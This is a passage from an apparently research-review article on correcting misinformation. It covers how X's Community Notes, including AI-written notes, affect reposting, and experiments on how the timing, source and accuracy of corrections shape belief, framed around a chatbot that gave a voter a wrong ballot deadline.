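The posts with and without notes may have differed in many ways, so the researchers built a "synthetic control" for each post with a note, which is a weighted average of posts that never got a note. They chose the weights so that the average closely followed the real post's views, replies, likes, reposts and pattern of spread before the note appeared, using data from at most the last 12 hours. They then used the average to estimate what would have happened to the post without its note.

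Suppose a post had 1,000 reposts when its note appeared and 1,200 two days later, while its synthetic control went from 1,000 to 1,400. The note would have halved the later reposts, from 400 to 200, but cut the total by only 14 per cent. The real results show a similar gap. The last column of the table divides the percentage fall in the total by the percentage fall after the note, which gives the share of activity that was still to come when the note appeared.

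| | Fall after the note | Fall over the post's life | Share still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% | 25% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% | 30% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% | 32% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% | 41% |

As a check, the researchers pretended that each note had appeared an hour earlier than it did. They found no effect during that hour, as expected if the synthetic controls were sound.

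The average post with a note got 2.73 million views, only 5.5 per cent fewer than the estimated 2.89 million it would have got without one. X doesn't itself reduce the visibility of posts with notes, according to Renault and colleagues, so views fall mainly because people share the post less. About 37 per cent of the views came after the note appeared, so those readers could see the correction next to the falsehood, a benefit that the 5.5 per cent doesn't include. The data can't show how many of them read or believed the note.

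Notes also shortened chains of reposts by more than the drop in total reposts would explain, while the largest number of reposts at any one step of the chain fell only in line with the total. Slaughter and colleagues suggest that a poster's own followers tend to share the poster's beliefs and so take less notice of a correction than people further along the chain. Notes may therefore have the least effect on the people most inclined to believe the post.

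### Quick notes and slow notes

The researchers divided the posts into four equal groups by how long the note took to appear.

| Time from post to note | Reposts prevented per post | Fall in later reposts | Fall in total reposts | Reposts still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 673 | 49.6% | 24.9% | 50% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 285 | 44.1% | 12.3% | 28% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 95 | 38.8% | 4.3% | 11% |
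| Over 47 hours | 2 | 6.2% | 0.1% | 2% |

The last column, calculated as before, also shows the largest share of reposts that any correction could have prevented at that moment. Even if X had stopped all further reposts after 12 to 23 hours, instead of attaching a note, it would have prevented only 28 per cent of the total.

When a note took more than 47 hours to appear, the post's later views were 13.6 per cent higher than in the synthetic controls, and its later replies were 27.0 per cent higher. Likes and reposts still fell, so the extra readers do not seem to have endorsed the post. A late note may remind people of a falsehood they had stopped looking at. A company that publicly corrects an old, little-noticed error could draw attention to it in the same way.

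Slaughter and colleagues call the comparison by speed an association, not a causal effect. Their method estimates what a note did to a given post, but nobody assigned the delays at random. Popular posts probably attract raters sooner and have more reposts to prevent, which would explain part of the difference between 673 and 2. Raters may also agree quickly about a blatant falsehood, such as an altered picture, and readers may be quick to stop sharing it. The researchers found unusually large effects for altered media. If subtler claims take longer to get a note, noting them earlier might not have worked as well as the top row suggests.

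This objection applies less to the share of reposts still to come, because almost every post has fewer reposts ahead of it as it ages. That shrinking share accounts for most of the decline from 24.9 to 4.3 per cent. The fall in later reposts changed much less across the same three groups, from 49.6 to 38.8 per cent.

### Two other estimates

Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, used a much larger sample, 237,677 posts. They paired each post that had a note with a post that had no note but a similar author, topic and tone. They compared how reposting changed in each pair around the time of the note, a method called difference-in-differences. This method assumes that reposting of both posts would have followed parallel trends without the note. The synthetic controls rely less on this assumption because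 they were fitted to each post's own history.

Renault and colleagues made a narrower comparison, between 575 posts whose notes had just reached the threshold (scores from 0.40 to 0.43) and 711 whose notes had just missed it (0.37 to 0.40). Notes this close in score are probably similar in quality, which makes it easier to separate the effect of displaying a note from the effect of its quality. But the sample is small, and the result may not apply to notes that nearly every rater found helpful.

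| Study | Posts from | Fall in later reposts | Fall in total reposts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slaughter and colleagues | March to June 2023 | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Chuai and colleagues (2024) | October 2022 to June 2024 | 62.0% | 15.3% |
| Renault and colleagues (2024) | December 2022 to December 2023 | 49.1% | 16.3% |

Much of the gap between 46 and 62 per cent seems to come from the different periods studied. Chuai and colleagues found that notes reduced later reposts by only about 25 per cent in the programme's first month but by about 70 per cent after 21 months. Their estimates for the four months that Slaughter and colleagues studied range from 45.6 to 55.2 per cent. The University of Giessen's *Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media*, the later, published version of Chuai and colleagues' paper, gives an overall figure of 61.2 per cent.

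The effect also grew with time, from 38.6 per cent in the first hour after a note appeared to 68.2 per cent in the twelfth. This may be because each repost a note prevents would have led to others later, as in the Hawkes process.

Chuai and colleagues estimated that if every note had appeared two hours after its post, total reposts would have fallen by 53.1 per cent instead of 15.3. This is the most optimistic estimate of what speed could achieve. It is also the least certain, because only 5.2 per cent of the notes appeared within four hours, which left little evidence of how such early notes work.

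### Authors who delete their posts

Some authors respond to a note by deleting the post. In Renault and colleagues' data, authors deleted 15.8 per cent of posts whose notes scored just above the threshold and 8.6 per cent of those just below. Chuai and colleagues also compared posts around the threshold and found that a displayed note raised the odds of deletion by 103 per cent, or 94 per cent in the published version. The share of posts deleted rises by a smaller percentage than the odds do. If authors would otherwise delete 10 per cent of posts, doubling the odds raises the share to about 18 per cent.

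A third, lower estimate is that users were 32 per cent more likely to delete a post with a public note than one with a note only volunteers could see, according to the University of Rochester. *Is 'crowd-checking' a cure for misinformation?* (Rochester Beacon, 2026) reports that the same study covered more than 250,000 posts and found that public notes also made users delete sooner. Renault and colleagues could not get repost data for deleted posts, so their estimate of how much notes reduce spread misses the cases in which a note worked best.

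A note on a false post doesn't seem to make its author more careful. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a correction. They found no significant overall change in how much people posted or how many of their posts were misleading, as judged by a language model. But the quarter of accounts that had been most misleading before the correction posted 10.2 per cent more after it.

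### Delays and coverage

In Chuai and colleagues' 2024 data, the median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post. A typical post had half of its reposts within 5.75 hours, but only 13.5 per cent of displayed notes had appeared by then. The delay had not obviously shortened by spring 2025, when Bobek and colleagues found a median of 21 hours for posts that users had asked Grok about.

For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours until somebody writes the first note and another 7.2 hours until raters reach a verdict. R Street found that the median rating time, counting only notes that reached a verdict, fell from about 7.5 hours in September 2025 to about 5 hours in early 2026.

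From September 2025 to March 2026, X displayed about 10 per cent of the 423,915 proposed notes in R Street's data. Some of the others were poor or unnecessary, and some had support from only one side, but many lacked ratings. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites an estimate that 91 per cent of posts with at least one proposed note never show any. Nobody knows how many misleading posts never get a proposed note.

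The shortage of ratings is getting worse. According to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), volunteers and AI programs submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, while ratings per note fell by 35 per cent. Total ratings therefore grew by only about 3 per cent (1.59 × 0.65 ≈ 1.03). Writing notes faster will do little to speed up correction if the notes then have to wait for ratings.

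### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let AI programs propose notes, which human volunteers still rate. Li and Bakker built one of these programs and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. It used a version of Grok to gather evidence and an OpenAI model to decide whether a note was needed and, if so, to write it. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings.

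The AI notes did not qualify for display sooner than human notes. Those that X eventually displayed took a median of 7.38 hours to qualify, compared with 5.90 for human notes, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. X also displayed a smaller share of the AI notes, 13.1 per cent compared with 18.0. The program started at a disadvantage, because X offered it a post only after enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66 per cent of the human notes came before the AI note, and earlier notes collect more ratings. Among notes written within an hour of each other, the AI and human notes did about equally well, and the AI notes qualified slightly sooner, after 4.61 hours compared with 5.55. That comparison covers only 190 AI notes, and neither difference was significant.

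AI programs can now start writing notes much earlier. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that X's Community Notes team built. In June 2026 it wrote 52 per cent of the notes that X displayed. Posts from its largest source had a median age of about three hours when they reached it, and a tenth reached it within nine minutes of being posted. On posts where both it and another writer had proposed a note, its note came first 60 per cent of the time.

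Three hours to reach the program and five hours of rating make about eight hours, less than half the older median of 18.1. Renault and colleagues found that posts had received about 50 per cent of their reposts after five hours and 80 per cent after 16, which suggests roughly 60 per cent after eight. A note that halved the remaining reposts would then cut the total by about 20 per cent. Even if AI wrote the note the moment the post appeared, the five hours of rating would limit the reduction to about 25 per cent. These rough figures assume that a post spreading at a typical speed gets a note after a typical delay, but popular posts probably get ratings sooner.

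AI has clearly increased the number of corrections. Miller and colleagues report that X displayed 86 per cent more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier. Their program wrote 52 per cent of the displayed notes, but its proposals received only 22 per cent of all ratings, partly because it deletes those that early raters dislike. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42 per cent had proposals only from AI. Some of these posts might have got a human note if the AI had not written one first, so the figure doesn't measure how many would have gone uncorrected without AI.

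R Street also found that X displayed 18.0 per cent of AI notes and 8.9 per cent of human notes. This seems to contradict Li and Bakker because R Street compared all notes, whereas Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts. AI programs work from posts that users have already questioned, while people also write notes on obscure posts that few raters see. R Street's comparison therefore reflects the choice of posts as well as the quality of the notes.

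### The accuracy of AI notes

In Li and Bakker's test, raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all found a larger share of AI notes helpful than of notes written by people. When raters criticised a note, they called AI and human notes incorrect about equally often (24.0 and 22.6 per cent of cases). They more often said that an AI note wasn't needed (36.6 per cent against 25.7), typically because the program had taken a joke or an opinion literally. Such notes take up time that raters could give to other corrections.

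A rater's opinion is weaker evidence than an expert's check. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97 per cent of a sample of notes on Covid vaccines entirely accurate, but that study appeared before AI programs could write notes. The 2026 evaluations of AI notes relied on ratings instead, and a confident note with credible-looking sources could persuade raters on both sides even if it were wrong.

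One false AI note spread without any approval. In October 2025, an AI program proposed a note saying that a video of a protest in Boston was from 2017, though the video was new. The rating rule kept the note off the original post. According to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), only some users could see the draft, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it that he later deleted. The program eventually corrected itself.

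A few programs now write many of the corrections, so one program's mistake could appear in many notes. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 per cent of visible notes, according to the publication Indicator. The program that Miller and colleagues describe uses two versions of Grok. If it makes the same mistake as the Grok reply bot, a user could get the same false answer from the bot and from a proposed note. Human raters might catch the error, but they would have to recognize that both answers were wrong.

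### False answers from chatbots

Most false replies from a bot like Grok will never get a note, even though they are public, because too few people see them. Miller and colleagues say that a note effectively needs ten ratings before X can display it, and the median Grok reply in Bobek and colleagues' data had only 44 views. X can automatically copy a note to other posts with the same image or link, which helps when many people share a fake picture. It would help less with a bot that words the same false answer differently each time.

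A private chat has no public post to attach a note to. X finds posts that may need a note from users' requests and from questions such as whether Grok thinks a post is true. A private answer prompts neither. If the Arizona screenshot had spread on X, a note could have warned people who saw the post after it was attached, but not the voters who had seen the wrong date only in their own chats.

The chatbot company could add a correction to each saved answer, but a voter would see it only if she reopened the chat. The company could also send her a message. Either way, its own staff would have to decide what was false and what to say instead, because volunteers with opposing views can't see the chat and so couldn't agree on the wording.

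The main benefit these studies measured was less reposting, which would not have helped the voter in Phoenix. She needed a correction that made her change the day in her diary, and we can't tell from repost counts how often a correction does that.

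## Experiments on when people are corrected

A voter who is given the wrong deadline on Wednesday might be less likely to accept a correction on Saturday than one that came within minutes, because she has had three days to get used to the wrong date. Data from X can't isolate this effect, since posts with late notes have also had longer to spread. Experimenters can isolate it by showing everyone the same falsehood and varying when the correction comes. In the formula for remaining harm, delay raises the share of people who act before they are corrected. The experiments test whether it also lowers p, the share of people a correction persuades.

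### What a falsehood leaves behind

Psychologists use the term *continued influence* for the effect that a falsehood still has on people's reasoning after a correction. This effect may remain even when people understand and remember the correction. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* describes the standard test. Participants read reports about an event such as a warehouse fire. Some read that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused it, and only some of those later read that this was wrong. Another group never reads about the liquids. Everyone then answers indirect questions, such as what could have caused the explosions. If the corrected group mentions the liquids more often than the group that never read about them, the falsehood still has some influence.

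Misinformation usually has only a small influence on people after it is corrected. Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of −0.05 between corrected misinformation and people's responses, equivalent to a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. The result was only just statistically significant. Some experiments find no continued influence. In one with 166 participants, reported in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures of the continued-influence effect*, people who had read both the falsehood and its correction did not differ significantly from people who had read only the correction.

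A later meta-analysis of corrections to falsehoods about science, by Chan and Albarracín, seemed much more pessimistic. It found an average effect of only 0.11 standard deviations, not significantly different from zero. *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) attributes this result to the way the analysis combined two measures. Suppose a falsehood raises average belief from 2 points to 6, and a correction lowers it to 4. The correction has removed 2 points of false belief and left 2 points behind. Chan and Albarracín counted what corrections removed as positive and what they left behind as negative, then pooled the two. In this example the result would be zero, even though the correction undid half of the falsehood's effect.

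Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defend the method on the grounds that they wanted to know whether corrections eliminate false beliefs, and that only 28 per cent of the experiments reported both measures. But they agree that corrections help, and estimate that benefit at 0.39 standard deviations. The true figure may be lower, because the pattern of results suggests that researchers tend not to publish experiments in which corrections failed. An earlier meta-analysis that was not limited to science estimated the benefit at 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations.

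A wrong ballot deadline is probably easier to correct than most of the claims in these studies, because few voters have any attachment to a deadline of "five business days". *The Promise and Peril of Real-Time Corrections to Political Misperceptions* (Garrett and Weeks, 2013) contrasts political beliefs with beliefs about the weather, which people readily update when the forecast changes because they have nothing invested in the old one.

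### Delays of minutes, days and a week

*Correcting Misinformation in News Stories* (Rich and Zaragoza, 2020) reports three experiments in which a mistake in a news story was corrected either minutes after people had read it or two days later. The experiments found no evidence that the delay made the correction less effective. Miller, Wissman and Peterson also compared ten minutes with two days in 2022 and found no significant overall difference, according to *The effect of correction timing on the continued influence effect of misinformation* (Jia, 2024). Both teams could have missed a small loss of effectiveness, but probably not a large one.

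Garrett and Weeks did find a difference, after a much shorter delay. They showed 574 Americans a blog post with false claims about who can see electronic health records. One group saw each false claim marked in red, with a fact-check at the bottom of the same page. Another group read the plain post, spent three minutes comparing pictures and then read the same fact-check. A third group got no correction until the study was over. On an accuracy scale from 7 to 49, the immediate correction raised scores by 5.2 points (about 0.6 standard deviations) and the delayed one by 3.3 points (about 0.4).

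The gap between the two corrections in the health-records study is more likely due to their presentation than to the three-minute delay, since only the immediate one pointed to the exact false phrases. If three minutes mattered that much, a two-day delay should have noticeably weakened the corrections in Rich and Zaragoza's experiments, and it didn't. Among people who already disliked electronic health records, the immediate correction worked no better than no correction, whereas the delayed one worked about equally well whatever people's attitudes. Garrett and Weeks found that opponents trusted the fact-check less when it appeared right beside claims they agreed with.

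Jia tested a longer delay by giving 86 Chinese students short stories containing a false detail and correcting it at once, after a day or after a week. When the correction offered another explanation of the event, students relied on the false detail more after a week than after either shorter delay. The delay explained about 8 per cent of the variation in how much they relied on it. When the correction came from an authoritative source instead, students relied on the detail more after a week than after a day, but not significantly more than when it was corrected at once. When students were asked directly about their beliefs, delay made the correction less effective only for stories that mattered less to them, and only when the correction offered another explanation.

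These results are weak evidence that corrections become less effective after a week, because Jia had no uncorrected group. In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, even participants who had never read a false cause relied on it more after a week's delay. The researchers suggest that people forgot the details of the reports and relied on whatever seemed plausible. Jia's students may have done the same, in which case their scores would have worsened however persuasive the correction was.

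Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections were less effective when there was a time lag, although studies with and without a lag may differ in other ways. Delay may also weaken corrections indirectly by allowing more exposures, since they found that corrections worked less well when people had already met the falsehood several times. If the voter in Phoenix asked the chatbot again on Thursday and saw the screenshot on Friday, a correction on Saturday would come after three exposures instead of one.

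### Before, with or after a headline

*Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in which 2,683 people rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some alongside it, and some just after rating it. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

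| When the tag appeared | Headlines misjudged a week later, compared with no tags | Belief in false headlines, on a 4-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 6.6% more in the first experiment, 5.7% fewer in the second | 0.04 higher (not significant) |
| During | 8.6% fewer | 0.08 lower |
| After | 25.3% fewer | 0.12 lower |

Tags shown after a headline probably did best because they acted as feedback. Someone who judges a headline true and then sees the word "false" is surprised, and people remember surprising feedback well. If the tag comes first, the reader may hardly read the headline, and so may not connect the tag with it when the headline reappears a week later.

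The advantage over tags shown with the headline came mostly from the true headlines. For false headlines, the difference between 0.08 and 0.12 was not significant. So a company that only wants to correct falsehoods has less reason to prefer one of these timings than the 25.3 per cent figure suggests.

The experiment also gives no reason to delay a correction. In the "after" condition, feedback came immediately after each headline, and nobody could act on a false headline before it was corrected. Brashier and colleagues think a longer gap might even help people remember, since delayed feedback sometimes does in classroom-style learning, but they did not test one. Participants also had to judge every headline. People who scroll past a post without judging it have no answer for the feedback to correct, so the benefit may be smaller on a real platform. People who ask a chatbot a question are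 paying attention, but they usually have no answer of their own until the chatbot supplies one.

### How quickly corrections fade

Corrections work best on the day people read them. Chae, Groeling and Song (2025), in *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, followed 6,983 people in two experiments and found that fact-checks changed beliefs immediately but most of the effect was gone within two weeks. In Rich and Zaragoza's experiments, belief in the mistake had begun to rise again two days after the correction.

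Some of this apparent fading happens because uncorrected beliefs change too. In *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, people who had read false claims with fact-checks gave them an average belief rating of 1.92 immediately afterwards and 3.82 at a later test. Among people who had read only the claims, belief also rose, from 3.88 to 5.06. The gap between the two groups shrank from 1.96 to 1.24, so nearly two-thirds of the correction's benefit remained. Even at the later test, the corrected group believed the claims no more than people who had never seen them, whose average rating was 4.29.

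Researchers disagree about why belief returns. Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2023), in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, link it to forgetting the correction. But Rich and Zaragoza saw belief return in people who still remembered being corrected. *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction*, a summary from the research group behind the two-week study, suggests that people still know the correction but no longer think of it when they need it, which would fit Rich and Zaragoza's result. Both explanations could be right, for different people or at different times.

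*Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* reports two experiments in which corrections that stated both the false detail and the true one kept belief in the false headlines lower at a delayed test than corrections that stated only one of them. For the Arizona error, such a correction would state that the deadline is Sunday the 8th, not Tuesday the 10th. A voter who had written "Tuesday" in her diary would then know which entry to change, and she would still have the right date there if she later forgot the correction.

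Repeating a correction helps somewhat. *Will Spacing Retractions Modulate the Continued Influence Effect?*, a master's thesis at Purdue University, found that two retractions worked no better than one, but three did. Spacing them out made no difference. In *One Dose Is Not Enough*, seeing the World Health Organization's graphics about Covid myths a second time preserved the benefit of the first viewing but didn't add to it. Chae and colleagues found that simple reminders about accuracy made the effects of corrections last significantly longer. A company that finds an error months before a deadline would therefore do well to send one correction immediately and another shortly before people need the fact.

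The Covid experiment also shows why a company should repair its chatbot before or when it notifies users. When participants encountered the misinformation again soon after the correction, the benefit disappeared. If the chatbot hasn't been repaired, a voter who asks it to confirm the notice could get the old deadline again.

### Falsehoods written by AI

Most of these experiments used news stories or headlines that people had written. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025) tested whether corrections also work on text from an AI. In its second experiment, with about 620 participants in six groups, misinformation influenced people's reasoning about as much when they thought it came from an AI as when they thought it came from a person. The data were about three times as likely if the source made no difference as if it did, which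 is moderate evidence that it made no difference.

Debunking the specific claim after people had seen it significantly reduced their reliance on it. A warning beforehand that discredited AI as a source did not, though the statistical evidence that the warning had no effect was very weak. The results still cast some doubt on whether the standard line under a chat window, that AI can make mistakes, is effective. A voter can't learn from that line which of the chatbot's many answers was wrong, so it can't replace a notice about the specific error.

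The participants read prepared text, whereas chatbot users ask their own questions and often continue the conversation. A falsehood that answers a personal question might be harder to correct, or it might be easier, since the students in Jia's study generally relied less on corrected details when the story mattered to them.

### Corrections that are wrong

If people believe a correction about as readily after two days as after ten minutes, a company can spend some time checking it without making it less persuasive. In *From TikTok to Telegram*, Hartwig, Biselli and colleagues (2026) give a reason to take that time. They showed 1,004 Americans 18 posts, half of them false, in imitations of TikTok, Telegram and X. Different groups saw the false posts with a professional fact-check, a community note, a list of warning signs or a prompt to think about accuracy. Other participants watched a video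 about manipulation techniques beforehand, and control groups got no help.

When the warnings were always right, fact-checks and lists of warning signs made people rate the false posts as significantly less accurate, and community notes had a weaker effect. In other groups, the researchers made the warnings wrong for 5 of the 18 posts, leaving three false posts unmarked and flagging two accurate ones. None of the warnings significantly improved people's judgements in those groups, and Katrin Hartwig told the research centre ATHENE, in *New study* (2026), that the benefit "disappeared completely".

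Part of that loss may simply come from the missing warnings. If three of nine false posts carry no warning, the average benefit across all nine should fall by a third even if people trust the other warnings as much as before. With only about 33 people in each group, an effect that shrank by a third or more could also easily lose statistical significance without reaching zero. Still, the results suggest that people trust a source of corrections less after noticing its mistakes. Hartwig and colleagues deliberately set a high error rate of 28 per cent so that participants would notice it, and they expect professional fact-checkers to do much better. AI fact-checkers may not do much better, given how often Grok and Perplexity contradicted each other.

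A rough calculation shows when checking a correction is worth the delay. Suppose many people get a wrong answer at once and, as in the earlier example of a late notice, act on it after two days on average. After two hours, when a quick notice could go out, 96 per cent of them have not yet acted. After a day of checking, 61 per cent have not. If a checked notice is right 99 per cent of the time, and a wrong notice does as much harm as a right one does good, the quick notice does more good as long as it has at least an 81 per cent chance of being right. If a wrong notice does three times as much harm, as one about a drug dose might, the quick notice needs about a 90 per cent chance of being right.

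These thresholds are too low for a company that will need users to believe its later notices, because the calculation includes only the harm from one message. But a company can sometimes send both a fast notice and a checked one. It can say within an hour that the deadline it gave may be wrong and link to the county's page, then send the confirmed date the next day. The first message is accurate as long as the doubt is real. But if a company sent such messages after every complaint, most would be false alarms, and users would learn to ignore them.

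### Beliefs and actions

*As a matter of fact, facts don't always matter* (2026), a dissertation from the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, concludes that corrections can debunk false claims but often have limited effects on people's attitudes and intentions. In Hartwig and colleagues' experiment, even flawless warnings did not significantly reduce people's willingness to share false posts. But X users do repost a post less once a note appears on it, so what people say in a survey about sharing may not match what they do.

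Attitudes matter most when a falsehood damages someone's reputation. In three experiments, *Belief Echoes* (Thorson, 2016) found that negative political information continued to affect attitudes after an effective correction, even an immediate one. A newer paper, *Did he or didn't he?*, describes three experiments in which participants read a claim about a man called John, such as that he had an affair, and some later read a retraction. It found only mixed evidence that the retracted claim still affected their impression of him. If a chatbot falsely accuses somebody of a crime, a fast correction may therefore leave some damage, but how much is uncertain.

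For a wrong deadline or dose, the correction has to arrive before the person acts, and attitudes hardly matter. If people waited two days on average before acting, 63 per cent would have acted by the end of the second day. Rich and Zaragoza detected no loss of persuasiveness over the same delay, so in cases like these a slow correction does its damage almost entirely by arriving after people have acted.

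If a false report causes someone to miss a vote, even a perfect correction afterward cannot undo that. Someone who sold shares because of a false report could buy them back, perhaps at a higher price. Learning the right dose doesn't help someone who has already taken too much of a drug, but a notice listing the symptoms of an overdose and who to call still could.

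## Experiments on who corrects people and through what channel

The voter in Phoenix could learn the right deadline from the county, a neighbour, a fact-checker, a second chatbot, the chatbot that misled her or that chatbot's maker. In the formula for remaining harm, the source mainly affects p, the chance that she believes the correction, and the channel mainly affects r, the chance that it reaches her. Researchers have measured p far more often than r.

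### The same warning from four sources

Horne (2024), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, varied only the source named on a warning label. He showed 2,049 American users of Facebook or Twitter eight posts each, half of them false. A control group saw no labels. For everyone else, each false post carried a warning attributed to the platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI tool. The table gives the average decreases compared with the control group, on scales from −1 to +1.

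| Source named on the label | Fall in trust in false posts | Fall in willingness to share them |
|---|---|---|
| AI tool | 0.160 | 0.068 |
| Fact-checkers | 0.127 | 0.072 |
| Other users | 0.117 | 0.045 (not significant) |
| Platform | 0.108 | 0.070 |

Whether there was a warning label mattered more than who issued it. The labels lowered trust by between 0.27 standard deviations, for the platform's, and 0.43, for the AI tool's, and the differences between sources were not significant after Horne adjusted for the number of comparisons. The source mattered more to people who distrusted news organisations. Among them, the AI label lowered trust by 0.47 standard deviations and the fact-checkers' label by 0.21, while the platform's label had no significant effect. Horne ran the experiment in May 2023, when most people had little experience of chatbots' mistakes, and all his labels were correct.

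Corrections from ordinary users seem to have little effect when they are only a line or two long. In *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025) tested such replies on 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom and found small effects.

In Horne's experiment the platform commented on other people's posts, so the result may not apply to a company that admits its own mistake. A closer case comes from the 1970s, when the US Federal Trade Commission made companies run adverts correcting their earlier claims. These adverts changed what people believed about the products and what they intended to buy, according to *Review of social science research on the impact of countermeasures* (Courchesne, Ilhardt and Shapiro, 2021). This is evidence that people can believe a company's correction of its own claims, at least when a regulator has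 ordered it.

### Fact-checks by older and newer models

Fact-checks written by an AI system can also be wrong. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5, a model now several generations old. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true, and asked some participants which they believed and others which they would share. Some participants saw ChatGPT's fact-checks, some could choose whether to open them, some saw fact-checks by humans, and some saw none.

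ChatGPT correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines but only 3 of the 20 true ones. It labelled 4 true headlines false and gave uncertain answers on the other 13. The human fact-checks widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 percentage points, while ChatGPT's had no significant effect on that gap. Belief in the true headlines that ChatGPT labelled false fell by 12.8 points, and belief in the false headlines on which it gave uncertain answers rose by 9.1 points.

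The difference in accuracy could explain the whole gap, so this doesn't show that people discount a correction because an AI wrote it. The human fact-checks worked mainly by raising belief in true headlines, which ChatGPT seldom confirmed. The 9.1-point rise also comes from just two headlines.

A newer model had much larger effects, both helpful and harmful. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) ran two experiments with 705 Americans in total. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each one with a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 with web search, and rated it again. The chatbots gave the right verdict on 80 to 91 per cent of headlines. The table shows the average change in trust in each experiment.

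| Chatbot's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.93 and +1.09 | −0.78 and −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96 and −1.02 | +0.45 and +0.27 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63 and +0.19 | −0.49 and −0.66 |

When chatbots called a true headline false, they did about as much harm as the good they did by calling it true. This supports the assumption, used in the earlier comparison of quick and checked notices, that a wrong notice does as much harm as a right one does good. The chatbots also gave very consistent verdicts on the same headline, so a wrong verdict would mislead most people who asked about it.

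The last row matters for a company that wants to warn users quickly that an answer may be wrong. When the chatbot said it couldn't verify a false headline, trust fell 63 to 78 per cent as much as it did when the chatbot called the headline false. This contradicts the result with ChatGPT 3.5, and it rests on more headlines. But He and colleagues didn't assign the verdicts at random, and a headline that a chatbot can't verify may already sound doubtful. They also had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of each change in trust may come from people thinking again about the headline.

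A second AI system can therefore correct people persuasively, as Renault and colleagues also found with fact-checks by bots on X. But it may make the same error as the first, as happened with the Arizona deadline.

### Expertise and trustworthiness

A source has expertise if it is in a position to know the truth, and trustworthiness if people can rely on it to tell them the truth. The Arizona county office should have both. A chatbot company might know that an answer was wrong and still have a motive to play it down.

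A source's trustworthiness seems to matter more than its expertise, as Courchesne and colleagues concluded from several of the 223 studies they reviewed. A correction probably works best when its source has both. In *Vaccination against misinformation*, people believed a falsehood more than its retraction when the retraction came from a source that was only expert or only trustworthy. When the source was both, the two beliefs did not differ significantly. However, Ecker and Antonio, in *Can you believe it?* (2021), found that falsehoods still influenced people substantially after retractions they rated as highly credible.

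The credibility of the original source matters too. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2025) argue in *Relative source credibility affects the continued influence effect* that it is rational to keep relying on a retracted claim if the person retracting it is less credible than the person who made it. By that logic, a voter who trusts her chatbot more than her neighbour has some reason to ignore the neighbour's correction. If the chatbot retracts its own answer, she has to choose between two statements from the same source, so it would help to tell her what changed, for example that the first answer came from an out-of-date page.

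*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment that changed how trustworthy an AI system seemed without changing the system. In it, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves, with GPT-4.1. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who had first read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28 per cent less. The warned participants also wrote more and argued more. The warning blamed skewed training data, so it may have made the model seem less competent as well as less honest.

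He and colleagues found much weaker political effects, even though they gave their chatbots a left-wing or right-wing slant. The chatbots were just as successful at lowering trust in false headlines when people felt far from their politics. Participants could see the slant in the chatbots' answers and in colour-coded links to left-wing or right-wing outlets, but nobody told them outright that a chatbot was biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison did tell people that, which may explain the difference. A chatbot's politics may have little effect on most corrections until somebody draws attention to them, which is most likely during an election.

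Experiments disagree about whether people prefer to hear a correction from a human. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people debate a Covid conspiracy theory with a chatbot and told some of them that it was a person. Confidence in the theory fell by 7.9 percentage points more than in a control group when people knew they were talking to an AI, and by 13.8 points more when they thought it was a human. People saw the supposed human as more neutral, which statistically accounted for about two-thirds of the difference. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, so those who remained may have been unusually trusting, although their initial beliefs were similar to those of the people excluded.

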